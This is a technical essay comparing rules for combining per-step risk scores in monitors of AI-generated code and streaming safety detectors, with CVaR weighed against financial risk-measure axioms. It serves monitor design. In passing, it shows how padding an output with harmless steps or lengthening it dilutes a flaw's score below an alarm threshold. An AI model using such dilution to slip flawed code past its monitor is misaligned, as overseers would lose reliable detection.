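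A simpler program recomputes CVaR from scratch after every step. Sorting the n scores each time takes time proportional to n log n. *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (Agrawal, Doko and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids the sort. It picks a random value, splits the list into values below, equal to and above it, and continues only with the part that contains the edge of the tail. Its expected time is proportional to n. On a workstation, it took 0.02 milliseconds for 1,000 values, compared with 0.03 for sorting, and 0.16 milliseconds for 10,000 values, compared with 0.35.

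These differences hardly matter for a code monitor. Even with sorting, recomputing CVaR after each step of a 1,000-step file would take at most about 30 milliseconds in total. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 25 milliseconds per call to its monitor for AI agents, which was designed to be fast. Scoring the steps will take nearly all of the time, so computing time is no reason to prefer the mean to CVaR.

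Choosing a software library carries a bigger risk because conventions differ. Agrawal and colleagues treat their values as rewards, so the tail contains the lowest values, and the level they specify is the tail fraction. A programmer who applied their definition directly to file A with a level of 0.90 would get 0.05, the average of the lowest 90% of the scores. The correct method is to reverse the sign of every score, use a level of 0.10, and reverse the sign of the result. Files A and B are a good test because a correct program must return 0.475 for A and 0.10 for B.

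### Other ways to emphasise high scores

For each rule, the table gives the formula, the value for each of the two finished files, and what the monitor must store between steps. The symbol Σ means the sum over all steps so far.

| Rule | Verdict score | File A | File B | Stored between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σ sᵢ / n | 0.0925 | 0.10 | Sum and n |
| Maximum | s₍₁₎ | 0.90 | 0.10 | Highest score |
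| VaR, q = 10% | Lowest v with at least 90% of scores at or below v | 0.05 | 0.10 | Sorted scores |
| CVaR, q = 10% | Average of the worst 10% | 0.475 | 0.10 | Sorted scores |
| Top-k mean, k = 3 | (s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎) / k | 0.333 | 0.10 | k highest scores |
| Log-mean-exp, θ = 10 | (1/θ) ln[Σ exp(θsᵢ) / n] | 0.601 | 0.10 | Sum of exponentials and n |
| Exponentially weighted average, τ = 0.1 | Σ sᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) | 0.897 | 0.10 | Two sums |
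| Exponential moving average, a = 0.5 | Highest Eₜ so far, where Eₜ = a sₜ + (1 − a) Eₜ₋₁ | 0.475 | 0.10 | Latest and highest E |
| Sliding window, w = 3 | Highest mean of w consecutive scores | 0.333 | 0.10 | Last w scores and highest mean |
| Consecutive high scores, c = 2 | Highest value of min(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) | 0.05 | 0.10 | Last score and highest minimum |

The at-least-one formula is just as easy to run on a stream. The monitor stores the chance that no step so far is flawed and multiplies it by 1 − s for each new score s.

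The **top-k mean** is CVaR with a tail of k steps instead of a fraction of the file. For k = 2, the two rules agree only on a 20-step file, unless the scores happen to be equal. The team must also decide how to compute the mean before step k. If it averages the scores so far, the verdict at step 1 equals the first score. If it divides by k from the start, a single score of 0.90 counts as only 0.30 when k is 3.

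**Log-mean-exp** applies an exponential function to each score, averages the results and converts the average back with a logarithm. Because the exponential grows quickly, high scores have the most influence on the result. In finance it is known as the entropic risk measure. In machine learning, *Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks* (2016) lists it with the mean and the maximum as one of three popular ways to combine scores. A small value of the parameter θ brings it close to the mean, and a large value brings it close to the maximum. For file A it is 0.151 at θ = 2 and 0.601 at θ = 10. Unlike CVaR, it can be computed from just one running sum and a count, whatever the length of the file.

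In an **exponentially weighted average**, each score's weight grows exponentially with the score itself, and the resulting average is the verdict. Lowering the temperature τ shifts more weight to high scores. For file A, the verdict is 0.143 at τ = 1, 0.240 at τ = 0.5 and 0.897 at τ = 0.1.

Yu and colleagues use this rule in SecCodePRM to combine the scores of code steps. Each score is a safety margin, equal to the probability that the step is safe minus the probability that it is vulnerable, so it runs from −1 to 1. This range is twice as wide as a risk score's, so a temperature of 1 on their scale corresponds to τ = 0.5 here.

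The temperature strongly affects how much weight a single item can get. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) derives an upper limit for scores between 0 and 1. At τ = 1, one step among 20 can get at most 12.5% of the weight, and the rule gets closer to the mean as the list grows. The attention probes that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini also use exponential weights, but they compute each weight from the model's activations with separately learned parameters, so a token's weight need not follow its score.

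### Rules that depend on the order of the steps

The mean, maximum, CVaR, top-k mean, log-mean-exp and exponentially weighted average of a file's scores do not depend on the order of its steps. Suppose a 20-step file has scores of 0.60 at steps 3 and 17 and 0.05 elsewhere. Its CVaR is 0.60, and would be the same if the two high scores were adjacent. In contrast, the highest mean over three consecutive steps is 0.233, and would be 0.417 if the high scores were adjacent. Ignoring order makes sense for local scores, since a flaw is just as serious when it is far from the next one. It is a drawback for prefix scores, because these rules cannot give the latest score priority over the ones it has superseded.

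An exponential moving average weights each score by its age, unlike the exponentially weighted average. Kramár and colleagues start theirs at zero. With a weight of 0.5, the moving average's highest value for file A is 0.475, the same as CVaR, because at step 8 it gives about half its weight to the score of 0.90 and half to the earlier scores of 0.05.

If the average starts at zero, a score of 0.90 at the first step raises it to only 0.45, so a flaw there counts for less than the same flaw later. Starting the average at the first score avoids this, but then a false spike at step 1 isn't smoothed.

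A sliding window gives equal weight to the last w scores and none to older ones. When a new score arrives, the monitor adds it to a running sum and subtracts the score that leaves the window. As with the top-k mean, the designer must decide how to handle the steps before the window is full. With w = 10, the highest mean of any full window in file A is 0.135. If the monitor also uses shorter windows before step 10, the highest mean is 0.156, at step 8. Kramár and colleagues also built a version that weights the tokens inside each window by learned attention weights before taking the highest average.

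Some monitors raise an alarm only after c consecutive scores of at least h. This rule fits the same pattern if the verdict score is the highest value that the minimum of the last c scores has reached, because the monitor then raises an alarm exactly when the verdict score is at least h. For c = 2, file A has a verdict score of 0.05 and ranks below file B, because file A's one high score has no other high score next to it. The two-part rule in HaloGuard 2.0 would not raise an alarm on file A either, because it does not act on a single score as low as 0.90.

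*DreamGuard* uses two scores to limit the delay that smoothing causes. Before an agent acts, one score estimates the danger of the action and the other estimates the risk accumulated over the run. The monitor smooths only the second score, with an exponential moving average and the mean of a recent window. It then combines the danger score and the two averages with a weighted form of the at-least-one formula, and interrupts the agent if the result is too high. A separate threshold on the unsmoothed danger score blocks an obviously harmful action immediately.

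The combined number is not a probability, because the formula counts the same scores twice, once in the moving average and once in the window mean. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds from the scores of safe runs, which does not require the number to be a probability.

### When a higher score lowers the verdict

If one step becomes riskier and nothing else changes, the verdict score should not fall. The exponentially weighted average can violate this requirement. With scores of 1 and 0 and a temperature of 0.5, it gives

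(1 × e² + 0 × e⁰) / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.881

If the second score rises to 0.2, the result is

(1 × e² + 0.2 × e⁰·⁴) / (e² + e⁰·⁴) ≈ 0.866

The verdict has dropped although the code has become riskier. It continues to fall until the second score reaches about 0.36 and does not return to its original value until the second score reaches about 0.63. Suppose the lower score comes first in a stream and the alarm threshold is 0.87. The monitor raises an alarm on scores of 0 and 1, but not on scores of 0.5 and 1, for which the verdict is 0.866.

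The fall happens because a higher score has two effects. It increases the quantity being averaged, but it also increases the weight of that step. If the step is still well below the average, the extra weight pulls the average down. Calculus gives the exact condition. Let W be the verdict and wᵢ the share of the total weight that step i receives. The rate at which W changes with sᵢ is

∂W/∂sᵢ = wᵢ × [1 + (sᵢ − W) / τ]

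The share wᵢ is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket, which is negative when sᵢ < W − τ. Raising a score therefore lowers the verdict whenever that score is more than τ below the verdict. In the example, W − τ is 0.881 − 0.5 = 0.381 and the second score starts at 0, so a small increase in that score lowers the verdict.

*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) derives the same rate for τ = 1 and finds that it is always positive. This is correct because two scores between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. For any τ below 1, however, some list has the defect. For example, if a long enough file scores 1 at every step except for a single 0, the verdict is close to 1 and the 0 is more than τ below it. On Yu and colleagues' scale, τ below 1 corresponds to a temperature below 2.

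Whether a file shows the defect depends on its scores. At τ = 0.5, file A does not, because its verdict of 0.240 is less than 0.5 above its 19 low scores. At τ = 0.1, the verdict is 0.897 and all 19 are in the affected range. If they all rise from 0.05 to 0.30, the verdict falls to 0.873. Low temperatures stop the mean from hiding a dangerous step, but they also make this defect more common.

Wang and colleagues also examined a rule that uses each score as its own weight, Σ sᵢ² / Σ sᵢ. Under this rule, raising a score lowers the verdict if the score is less than half the verdict. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give 1.00, but raising the 0 to 0.2 lowers the verdict to 0.867. They consider this an advantage in training, because when a recording contains a sound, the rule pushes high scores up and low scores down, so the system learns where the sound is. In their tests, this rule gave the best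 balance between missed and false detections of individual sounds. A rule that works well for training a scorer can therefore be a poor choice for combining its scores in a monitor.

Log-mean-exp does not have this defect, because its rate of change with respect to sᵢ, exp(θsᵢ) / Σ exp(θsⱼ), is always positive. At θ = 2 (τ = 0.5), scores of 1 and 0 give 0.717, and raising the second score to 0.2 gives 0.745. A team that uses the exponentially weighted average can switch to log-mean-exp with θ = 1/τ, and the monitor still needs only running totals. The alarm threshold must change too, because log-mean-exp never exceeds the exponentially weighted average at the same setting and is usually lower. For file A at τ = 0.1, log-mean-exp is 0.601 and the exponentially weighted average is 0.897.

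CVaR avoids the defect because its weights depend only on rank. When one score rises, the score at every rank either rises or stays the same. Each rank keeps its weight, and no weight is negative, so the weighted average cannot fall. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR has this property, called monotonicity, which is one of the axioms for a coherent risk measure.

However, CVaR can stay the same. The 20-step file has one score of 0.90, one of 0.60 and 18 of 0.05. Raising one of the 0.05 scores to 0.55 leaves CVaR at 0.75, because that step is still outside the tail. Log-mean-exp at θ = 10 rises only from 0.606 to 0.608.

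## Whether the financial argument for CVaR applies to code steps

CVaR is respected in finance because it satisfies four axioms, including monotonicity. VaR violates one of the others, and international banking rules have replaced it with CVaR. Whether this history is a reason to use CVaR for code steps depends on how closely a list of step scores resembles a list of possible losses.

### Why finance moved from VaR to CVaR

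Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Let X and Y be the uncertain losses of two portfolios, and ρ(X) the money their owner should hold against X. The axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if X is never larger than Y, whatever happens, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss c raises the risk by exactly c, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
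- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number b multiplies the risk by b, so ρ(bX) = bρ(X).
- Subadditivity: the risk of two portfolios together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

VaR was then the main tool for measuring risk, and it can violate subadditivity. Heath explained in a talk, also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, that VaR can therefore discourage a bank from spreading its risks. He added that the bank cannot divide an overall VaR limit among its activities, because activities that each stay within their share may together exceed the total.

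Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each of which loses 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. At the 95% level (q = 5%), the VaR of each loan is 0, because the loss is 0 in 96% of cases. The chance that at least one loan defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. By this measure, the bank would look safer if it lent the whole amount to one borrower.

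CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes. For one loan, that tail consists of the 4% of cases with a loss of 100 and another 1% with no loss. For the pair, both loans default in 0.16% of cases, and one default fills the other 4.84% of the tail:

- One loan: (0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 80
- Both loans: (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2

The pair's CVaR of 103.2 is well below 80 + 80 = 160, the CVaR of lending the whole amount to one borrower. The bank therefore lowers its CVaR by spreading its loans.

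Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that CVaR satisfies all four axioms for any distribution of losses with a finite average, and that CVaR and expected shortfall are the same quantity. They also showed that the shortcut of averaging all losses at or beyond VaR can fail subadditivity, as VaR does. If the two loans never default together, the shortcut gives 4 for each loan and 100 for the pair. The same shortcut gave 0.0925 for file A, whose CVaR is 0.475.

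The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank regulation, adopted expected shortfall to capture "tail risk" in banks' trading. Banks had held far too little capital against their trading books before the financial crisis, according to the *Revised market risk framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements. The old rules used VaR at the 99% level and the new ones use expected shortfall at 97.5%, according to AnalystPrep's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*, a study guide. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The change therefore matters mainly when extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

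Basel endorses expected shortfall only in its rules for banks that use their own risk models, and a bank can choose a standardised approach instead. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS both did. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect a planned reform to increase the use of internal models only slightly. The BIS also defines expected shortfall as the average of losses exceeding VaR, a shortcut that is unsafe to program from because it gives no answer for file B.

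### The four axioms on step scores

One can apply the axioms to code by treating each step of a file as an equally likely scenario and the step's score as the loss in that scenario. The formula for the CVaR of a file's scores relies on the same assumption.

Monotonicity carries over easily, and any monitor needs it, although the exponentially weighted average can lack it.

Translation invariance makes less sense for code. In finance, the constant c is money that the bank is certain to lose. Adding 0.05 to every step score has no such meaning. If the scores are probabilities, it adds one expected flaw to a file of 20 steps and ten to a file of 200. Every score in file B is 0.05 higher than in file C, but if the steps are independent, the chance of at least one flaw is 24 percentage points higher (88% against 64%), while translation invariance requires a difference of five. The correct formula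 for combining independent risks therefore violates the axiom and is not coherent. The axiom does help when a scorer's error is constant. If every score is 0.05 too high, so are the mean, the maximum and CVaR, and the team can correct this by raising the alarm threshold by 0.05.

Positive homogeneity means that a bank can switch from pounds to pence without changing any decision. Probabilities have no units to change, and doubling a score of 0.60 gives an impossible value. Files B and C violate this axiom too, because doubling every score in C does not double its 64%. Log-mean-exp also violates it. At θ = 10 it gives file A 0.601, but halving all of A's scores reduces the result to 0.174 instead of 0.300. Neither violation is a reason to reject a rule for a monitor whose scores stay on one scale.

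Subadditivity concerns losses that add up within one scenario. The nearest equivalent in code is a monitor that adds two scorers' scores at each step, for example one for injection flaws and one for leaked passwords. Suppose that in a 20-step file the injection scorer gives 0.90 at step 3, the password scorer gives 0.90 at step 17, and both give 0 everywhere else. With q = 5%, each scorer's list has a VaR of 0, but the combined list has a VaR of 0.90, as with the loans. CVaR is 0.90 for all three lists. Because CVaR is subadditive, limiting each scorer's CVaR guarantees a limit on the CVaR of the combined scores, which is an advantage for a monitor that adds them.

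Joining two files end to end lengthens the list of steps instead of adding scores together. Suppose one file has a single step at 1.00 and 19 at 0, while another has 20 steps at 0.50. At q = 10%, both have a CVaR of 0.50. The joined file has 40 steps and a tail of four, so its CVaR is (1.00 + 3 × 0.50) / 4 = 0.625, higher than that of either part. Joining can also lower CVaR. If the model adds 20 harmless steps with scores of 0.05 to file A, CVaR falls from 0.475 to 0.2625.

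A team may want a guarantee that adding harmless code never lowers the combined risk score, since otherwise padding can hide a flaw. This property is not one of the axioms. The table shows which rules have it and which axioms each rule satisfies for files of a fixed length.

| Rule | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity | Harmless code never lowers the verdict |
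|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CVaR, q = 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top-k mean, after k steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VaR, q = 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Log-mean-exp | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exponentially weighted average, τ below 1 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| At least one flaw (1 − product) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

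Majumdar and Pavone (2017) point out in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that the mean and the maximum satisfy all four coherence axioms. Coherence is therefore a reason to reject VaR, but not a reason to prefer CVaR, which is also coherent, to the mean or the maximum.

### Possible losses and steps that are already there

The bank with two loans faces several possible futures and will experience only one. The worst of them may never happen, so it makes sense to weight each loss by its probability. The steps of a file, by contrast, are all present together. The only uncertainty about step 8 of file A is whether it is flawed, and its score of 0.90 already expresses that. Each step's weight of 1/20 is a probability only if someone picks a step at random.

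The difference is clearer when CVaR is written as a worst-case average, as in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). CVaR is the highest expected loss possible if each scenario's true probability can be up to 1/q times the assumed one. For a single loan at q = 5%, the limit is 20 times, so the probability of default could be 80% instead of 4%. The expected loss would then be 80, which is the loan's CVaR. Using CVaR is a reasonable precaution for a bank that doubts its own estimates.

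For file A at q = 10%, the limit is ten times a step's original weight of 1/20, so a single step can receive at most half the total weight. The worst case puts half on step 8 and half on a harmless step, which gives 0.475. Nothing about the file justifies this limit. An attacker who has read the code can concentrate entirely on step 8, and a computer that runs the file executes all 20 steps. The limit makes sense, however, for a reviewer who will read exactly two steps.

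### Steps, continuations and outputs

A monitor can apply CVaR to three different lists, and the formula is the same for all of them.

| Values in the list | How they occur | What CVaR at q = 10% measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the steps in one file | All together | Average score of the riskiest tenth of the steps |
| Damage from each possible continuation of a prefix | Only one will happen | Average damage in the worst 10% of continuations |
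| Damage from each of many outputs | One result for each output | Average damage from the worst 10% of outputs |

**Continuations.** CVaR keeps its financial meaning when applied to continuations because the model will write only one of the possible ones. Kavumba and colleagues, for example, trained their scorer on the average danger of 16 continuations, and a team could use the average of the worst ones instead. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), Pan, Tian and colleagues similarly apply a tail measure to sampled outcomes of an AI agent's next action.

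If every continuation is either flawed or not, CVaR gives no information beyond the probability of a flaw. Suppose a share p of the continuations is flawed, with a loss of 1 each. CVaR over the worst share q of continuations is then p/q, up to a maximum of 1. At q = 10%, it is 0.40 when p is 4% and 1 whenever p is 10% or more. A threshold on p is simpler and works over the whole range of p. Majumdar and Pavone also consider a limit on the probability of a bad event suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for costs that vary in size.

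CVaR becomes useful when the amount of damage varies. Suppose after one prefix the model is certain to use an outdated hash function, which causes 1 unit of damage. After another, there is a 2% chance of a command-line injection that causes 50 units, and otherwise no damage. The expected damage is 1 unit in both cases, but CVaR at q = 10% is 1 for the first prefix and (0.02 × 50) / 0.10 = 10 for the second. A company that can absorb many small losses but not one large one has good reason to rank the second prefix as riskier, as CVaR does.

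The drawback is that rare continuations are hard to sample. A sample of 16 will miss an event with a 2% probability 72% of the time. At q = 10%, the tail of that sample is only 1.6 continuations, so the verdict depends on two of them. Löhr and colleagues warn that estimated distributions are least reliable in the tail, where CVaR is most sensitive.

A monitor that recomputes this CVaR after every step can give contradictory results. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) treats risk over several periods as a separate problem, partly because new information arrives along the way. Suppose the next step will take a program down one of two equally likely routes. On route 1, the damage will be 100 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. On route 2, it will be exactly 50. At q = 10%, CVaR will be 50 after the next step, whichever route the program takes. Before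 that step, however, the worst 10% of outcomes consists of 2.5 percentage points with damage of 100 and 7.5 points with damage of 50, so CVaR is 62.5. With an alarm threshold of 60, the monitor stops an output that it would certainly have passed one step later.

The mean and the maximum cannot produce this contradiction, because the present mean is the average of the possible later means and the present maximum is the highest of the possible later maximums. In Majumdar and Pavone's remedy, the monitor works backwards, computing CVaR for the last step, then the CVaR of those values one step earlier, and so on to the present. For the two routes, this gives 50 both now and later.

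But the nested calculation can be extremely cautious. Suppose damage of 100 requires two unlucky steps in a row, each with a probability of 10%. The damage has a 1% probability, and ordinary CVaR at q = 10% is 10. The nested version gives 100, the same as the maximum. The effect could be much stronger over 20 steps. Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting for sequences of decisions but admit that the result is harder to interpret.

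CVaR also keeps its financial meaning when each value is the damage from a whole output. Chen and colleagues use it this way to limit the harm from a chat model's worst responses across many prompts. Subadditivity is useful here too. If two departments use the same coding model, their monthly losses add up, and an insecure pattern that the model repeats can cause losses in both at once. Even then, the CVaR of the company's total loss is no greater than the sum of the two departments' CVaRs. The company can use its total CVaR to help decide whether a model and its monitor are safe enough to use, but not to determine whether a particular file deserves an alarm.

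### An argument from robotics

Majumdar and Pavone make the best case for using the axioms outside finance. They argue that the two usual measures of a robot's risk, the average and the worst case, are both unsatisfactory. A passenger would not be reassured to hear that a self-driving car avoids crashing on average, and a car that had to rule out every crash could never drive. For a measure between these two, they imagine an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot goes into service, its owner must deposit enough money to cover the costs it may cause. The size of this deposit is the measure of risk.

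The four axioms are then plausible rules for the agency. For example, a robot that costs less than another in every possible situation should not need a larger deposit. Majumdar and Pavone add two more axioms. If two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both should equal the sum of their separate deposits, because one cost cannot offset the other. Tasks with the same distribution of costs should need the same deposit.

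Two of their examples show how measures that break the axioms can fail. In the first, a robot has two controllers. Across four equally likely situations, the first controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4, so the first is never worse. Yet a popular measure, the mean plus the variance, rates the first as riskier, at 3.75 against about 3.44, because the second varies less. In the other example, VaR at q = 30% rates a plan with a 20% chance of a ten billion cost as less risky than a plan whose cost never exceeds 3, because the ten billion lies beyond the quantile and the riskier plan's cost at the quantile is 0.01 lower.

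The argument works equally well for code if the deposit covers the damage a file may cause after a company merges it. The loss is then a sum of money, and only one outcome will occur. This supports taking CVaR across continuations or outputs when a team can estimate damage, but not across step scores, because Majumdar and Pavone start by assuming that costs are monetary, and a score of 0.90 is not an amount of money.

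Their rule about equal distributions also fails for steps. If a model writes file A's code twice in one file, the result has 40 steps, two of which score 0.90. The distribution of scores and the CVaR are the same as in A, but the expected number of flaws doubles from 1.85 to 3.70.

Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity applies to tasks that a robot cannot perform separately. Their example is a humanoid robot that must keep its body upright and its gaze on a target at the same time. Program steps are often inseparable too. For example, if step 17 opens a file whose name step 4 took from a web request, it makes little sense to assess the risk of step 17 alone.

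A more modest argument for CVaR over steps is that it offers a compromise between the mean and the maximum. This might well reduce a monitor's errors, but only tests on code can show whether it does. The axioms don't settle this, because CVaR is equally coherent at every tail size, from q = 100% down to the smallest tail.

### Robustness and the problem of checking forecasts

CVaR also has critics within finance. In *Robustness and Sensitivity Analysis of Risk Measurement Procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) studied how much one extra data point can change a risk estimate. There is usually a limit for VaR, however large the new loss, but none for CVaR. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 outputs that caused no damage. At q = 10%, one more output with damage of 10,000 raises CVaR from 0 to about 100, and one with damage of 100,000 raises it to about 1,000. VaR stays at 0 in both cases.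 Cont and colleagues found a general conflict between subadditivity and this kind of robustness. One compromise they discussed is to average the tail without its most extreme part.

The objection is weaker for step scores, because they cannot exceed 1. Changing one score can move CVaR by at most 1/(qn), or 0.5 in a 20-step file with q = 10%. More importantly, a bank's data point is a past observation that may be a poor guide to the future, whereas a high step score concerns code that is in the file now. VaR is robust in file A only because it ignores step 8. CVaR's sensitivity does mean that one badly wrong score can trigger an alarm. The objection remains strong for continuations and outputs, because the damage may have no upper limit and a single sample can dominate the estimate.

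CVaR is sometimes easier to estimate than VaR. Suppose exactly 10% of a model's outputs cause 50 units of damage and the rest cause none. Acerbi and Tasche show that in such cases the sample's 90th percentile, which estimates VaR, keeps jumping between 0 and 50 however large the sample grows. The average of the worst tenth, which estimates CVaR, settles at 50. Chen and colleagues also found the uncertainty of a CVaR estimate easier to calculate, because for VaR it depends on how densely the losses cluster around the quantile.

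A separate difficulty is comparing CVaR forecasts fairly, which requires a penalty that is lowest on average for the forecaster who reports the true value. Squared error is such a penalty for the mean. For VaR, an asymmetric version of absolute error works, penalising forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. Gneiting (2011) showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that no such penalty exists for CVaR.

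The two routes with CVaRs of 50 show why. If a suitable penalty existed, the best forecast would be 50 on each route. Before the program takes either route, the expected penalty of any forecast is the average of its expected penalties on the two routes, so 50 would be the best forecast there too. But the true CVaR at that point is 62.5, so no penalty can make the true CVaR the best forecast in all three cases.

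This became a practical matter for banks when regulators proposed to set capital by expected shortfall but continue to test the banks' models with VaR. The combination looked odd to some, according to *In-depth introduction*, an article on expected shortfall from the trade publication Risk.net. Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, then showed that suitable penalties do exist if the forecaster reports VaR and CVaR together. Let v be the forecast of VaR, e the forecast of CVaR and x the loss that occurs. When CVaR is positive, one such penalty is

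[v + max(0, x − v) / q] / e + ln e

The average of the part in square brackets is the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula. It is lowest when v is the true VaR, and it then equals the true CVaR. If that average is m, the average penalty is m/e + ln e, which is lowest when e equals m. For the single loan, m is 80 when v is 0. Forecasting the correct CVaR of 80 gives an average penalty of 5.38, and forecasting 40 gives 5.69.

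None of this affects CVaR over the steps of a file, which is arithmetic on known scores. It does affect a team training a scorer to predict the CVaR of the damage from a prefix. The obvious method is to sample 16 continuations, compute the CVaR of their damage and train on that number with squared error. The scorer would then learn the average of many small-sample estimates, which is too low. For a 2% chance of 50 units of damage at q = 10%, that average is about 9.4 instead of the true CVaR of 10. A scorer that also predicts VaR can be trained on each continuation separately with Fissler and Ziegel's penalty, which avoids this bias.

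## How length and step boundaries change the verdict

Files A and B have 20 steps each, but real outputs vary widely in length. In the test sets that Yu and colleagues used for SecCodePRM, flawed samples average 14 steps in one collection and 182 in another. The mean and CVaR both dilute a single high score as harmless steps accumulate. The maximum preserves that score but produces more false alarms as the output grows.

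### One dangerous step in a long file

Suppose one of T steps scores h and all the others score b. The mean is

b + (h − b) / T

CVaR equals the maximum, h, until T exceeds 1/q. After that it is

b + (h − b) / (qT)

With q = 10%, CVaR is as far above b after 200 steps as the mean is after 20. Dilution still happens with CVaR, but it takes ten times as many steps.

In a streaming monitor, the verdict peaks when the dangerous step arrives, so T is the number of steps up to that moment. With an alarm threshold of a, the mean raises an alarm only when T is at most (h − b) / (a − b). The limit for CVaR is 1/q times as high. The table uses b = 0.05, h = 0.90 and a = 0.30.

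| Rule | Latest step at which the 0.90 raises an alarm | Verdict if it arrives at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 0.054 |
| Exponentially weighted average, τ = 0.5 | 14 | 0.073 |
| CVaR, q = 10% | 34 | 0.093 |
| Log-mean-exp, θ = 10 | 439 | 0.374 |
| Exponentially weighted average, τ = 0.1 | 11,796 | 0.867 |
| Top-k mean, k = 3 | Any | 0.333 |
| Maximum | Any | 0.90 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would move the limits to step 17 for the mean and step 170 for CVaR. The table leaves out the at-least-one formula because it would exceed 0.30 after seven harmless steps, before any flaw appeared.

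At a low temperature, the exponentially weighted average dilutes a high score slowly as the number of steps grows. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* shows that when one of T steps scores 1 and the rest score 0, the high-scoring step receives half the total weight if 1/τ, the inverse of the temperature, equals ln(T − 1). That value is 2.9 for 20 steps, 5.3 for 200 and 7.6 for 2,000. A team could lower the temperature as the file grows, but at low temperatures, raising a step's score more often lowers the verdict.

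If m steps score h, rather than just one, the mean is b + (m/T)(h − b), and CVaR stays at h as long as m/T is at least q. Longer code therefore doesn't lower either score if the number of flawed steps grows in proportion to T, but both scores fall toward b in a long file with only one flaw.

### False alarms in long outputs

The maximum doesn't dilute scoring errors either. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) points out that one wrong score can cause a harmless sample to be flagged.

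If each harmless step has a probability p of a false alarm and false alarms are independent, the maximum rule flags an output of T harmless steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. At p = 0.1%, this probability is 2% for 20 steps, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. The next table compares the maximum with other rules, assuming that a false alarm scores 0.90 and every other step scores 0.05. The top-k mean and the sliding window divide by three even when there are fewer than three steps.

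| Rule and threshold | High scores needed for an alarm | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, 0.30 | One | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| CVaR, q = 10%, 0.30 | One by step 34, two by step 68, and so on | 2.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Mean, 0.30 | One by step 3, two by step 6, and so on | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top-k mean, k = 3, 0.50 | Two anywhere | 0.02% | 1.7% | 59% |
| Sliding window, w = 3, 0.50 | Two within three steps | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

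CVaR's rate levels off at 3.4% because a single high score after step 34 no longer triggers an alarm. This prevents false alarms from isolated errors, but it also misses real flaws that produce only one high score. CVaR can therefore beat the maximum on long files only if real flaws tend to produce several high scores and errors tend to produce one. The top-k mean and the window rely on the same difference.

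Scoring errors on code are unlikely to be independent, since one misjudged variable can raise the scores of several steps. Suppose errors come in runs of five consecutive steps, while each step still has a 0.1% chance of an error. The maximum then flags only 3.9% of flawless 200-step outputs and 33% of 2,000-step outputs. But the window's rate at 2,000 steps rises from 0.4% to 33%, because every run contains two adjacent errors.

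Each prefix contains all the earlier ones, as Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, so prefix scores are especially prone to such runs.

In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector with their reimplementation of an earlier one, *Kelp* (2025), on six combinations of chat model and benchmark. When Kelp judged only complete responses, it wrongly flagged 2.6% to 9.2% of the safe ones. When a high score at any token was enough to flag a response, the range was 6.7% to 12.2%, and the rate rose in all six combinations. The Kelp paper had already explained that if training checks only the last token's score, nothing keeps the earlier scores stable, and one bad score stops the response.

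TRACE largely avoids this increase. In five of the six cases, its false-alarm rate was lower for streaming than for its separate verdict on complete responses. It accumulates risk with the at-least-one formula, and training compares the final accumulated risk with the label of the whole response. Since this risk never falls, its last value is its highest, and no earlier peak can cause an extra alarm. But the risk assigned to each token has to be tiny. At 0.001 per token, a harmless response would reach TRACE's threshold of 0.5 after 693 tokens.

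Garg and colleagues sorted the safe responses into five equal groups by length. On the S-Eval benchmark, both detectors made most of their false alarms in the longest group, while results on the WildGuard benchmark were less uniform. Long responses give the score more chances to cross the threshold, but they may also be harder to judge, which could explain some of the false alarms. A threshold that rises with length can offset the growth in false alarms, but it also causes more misses.

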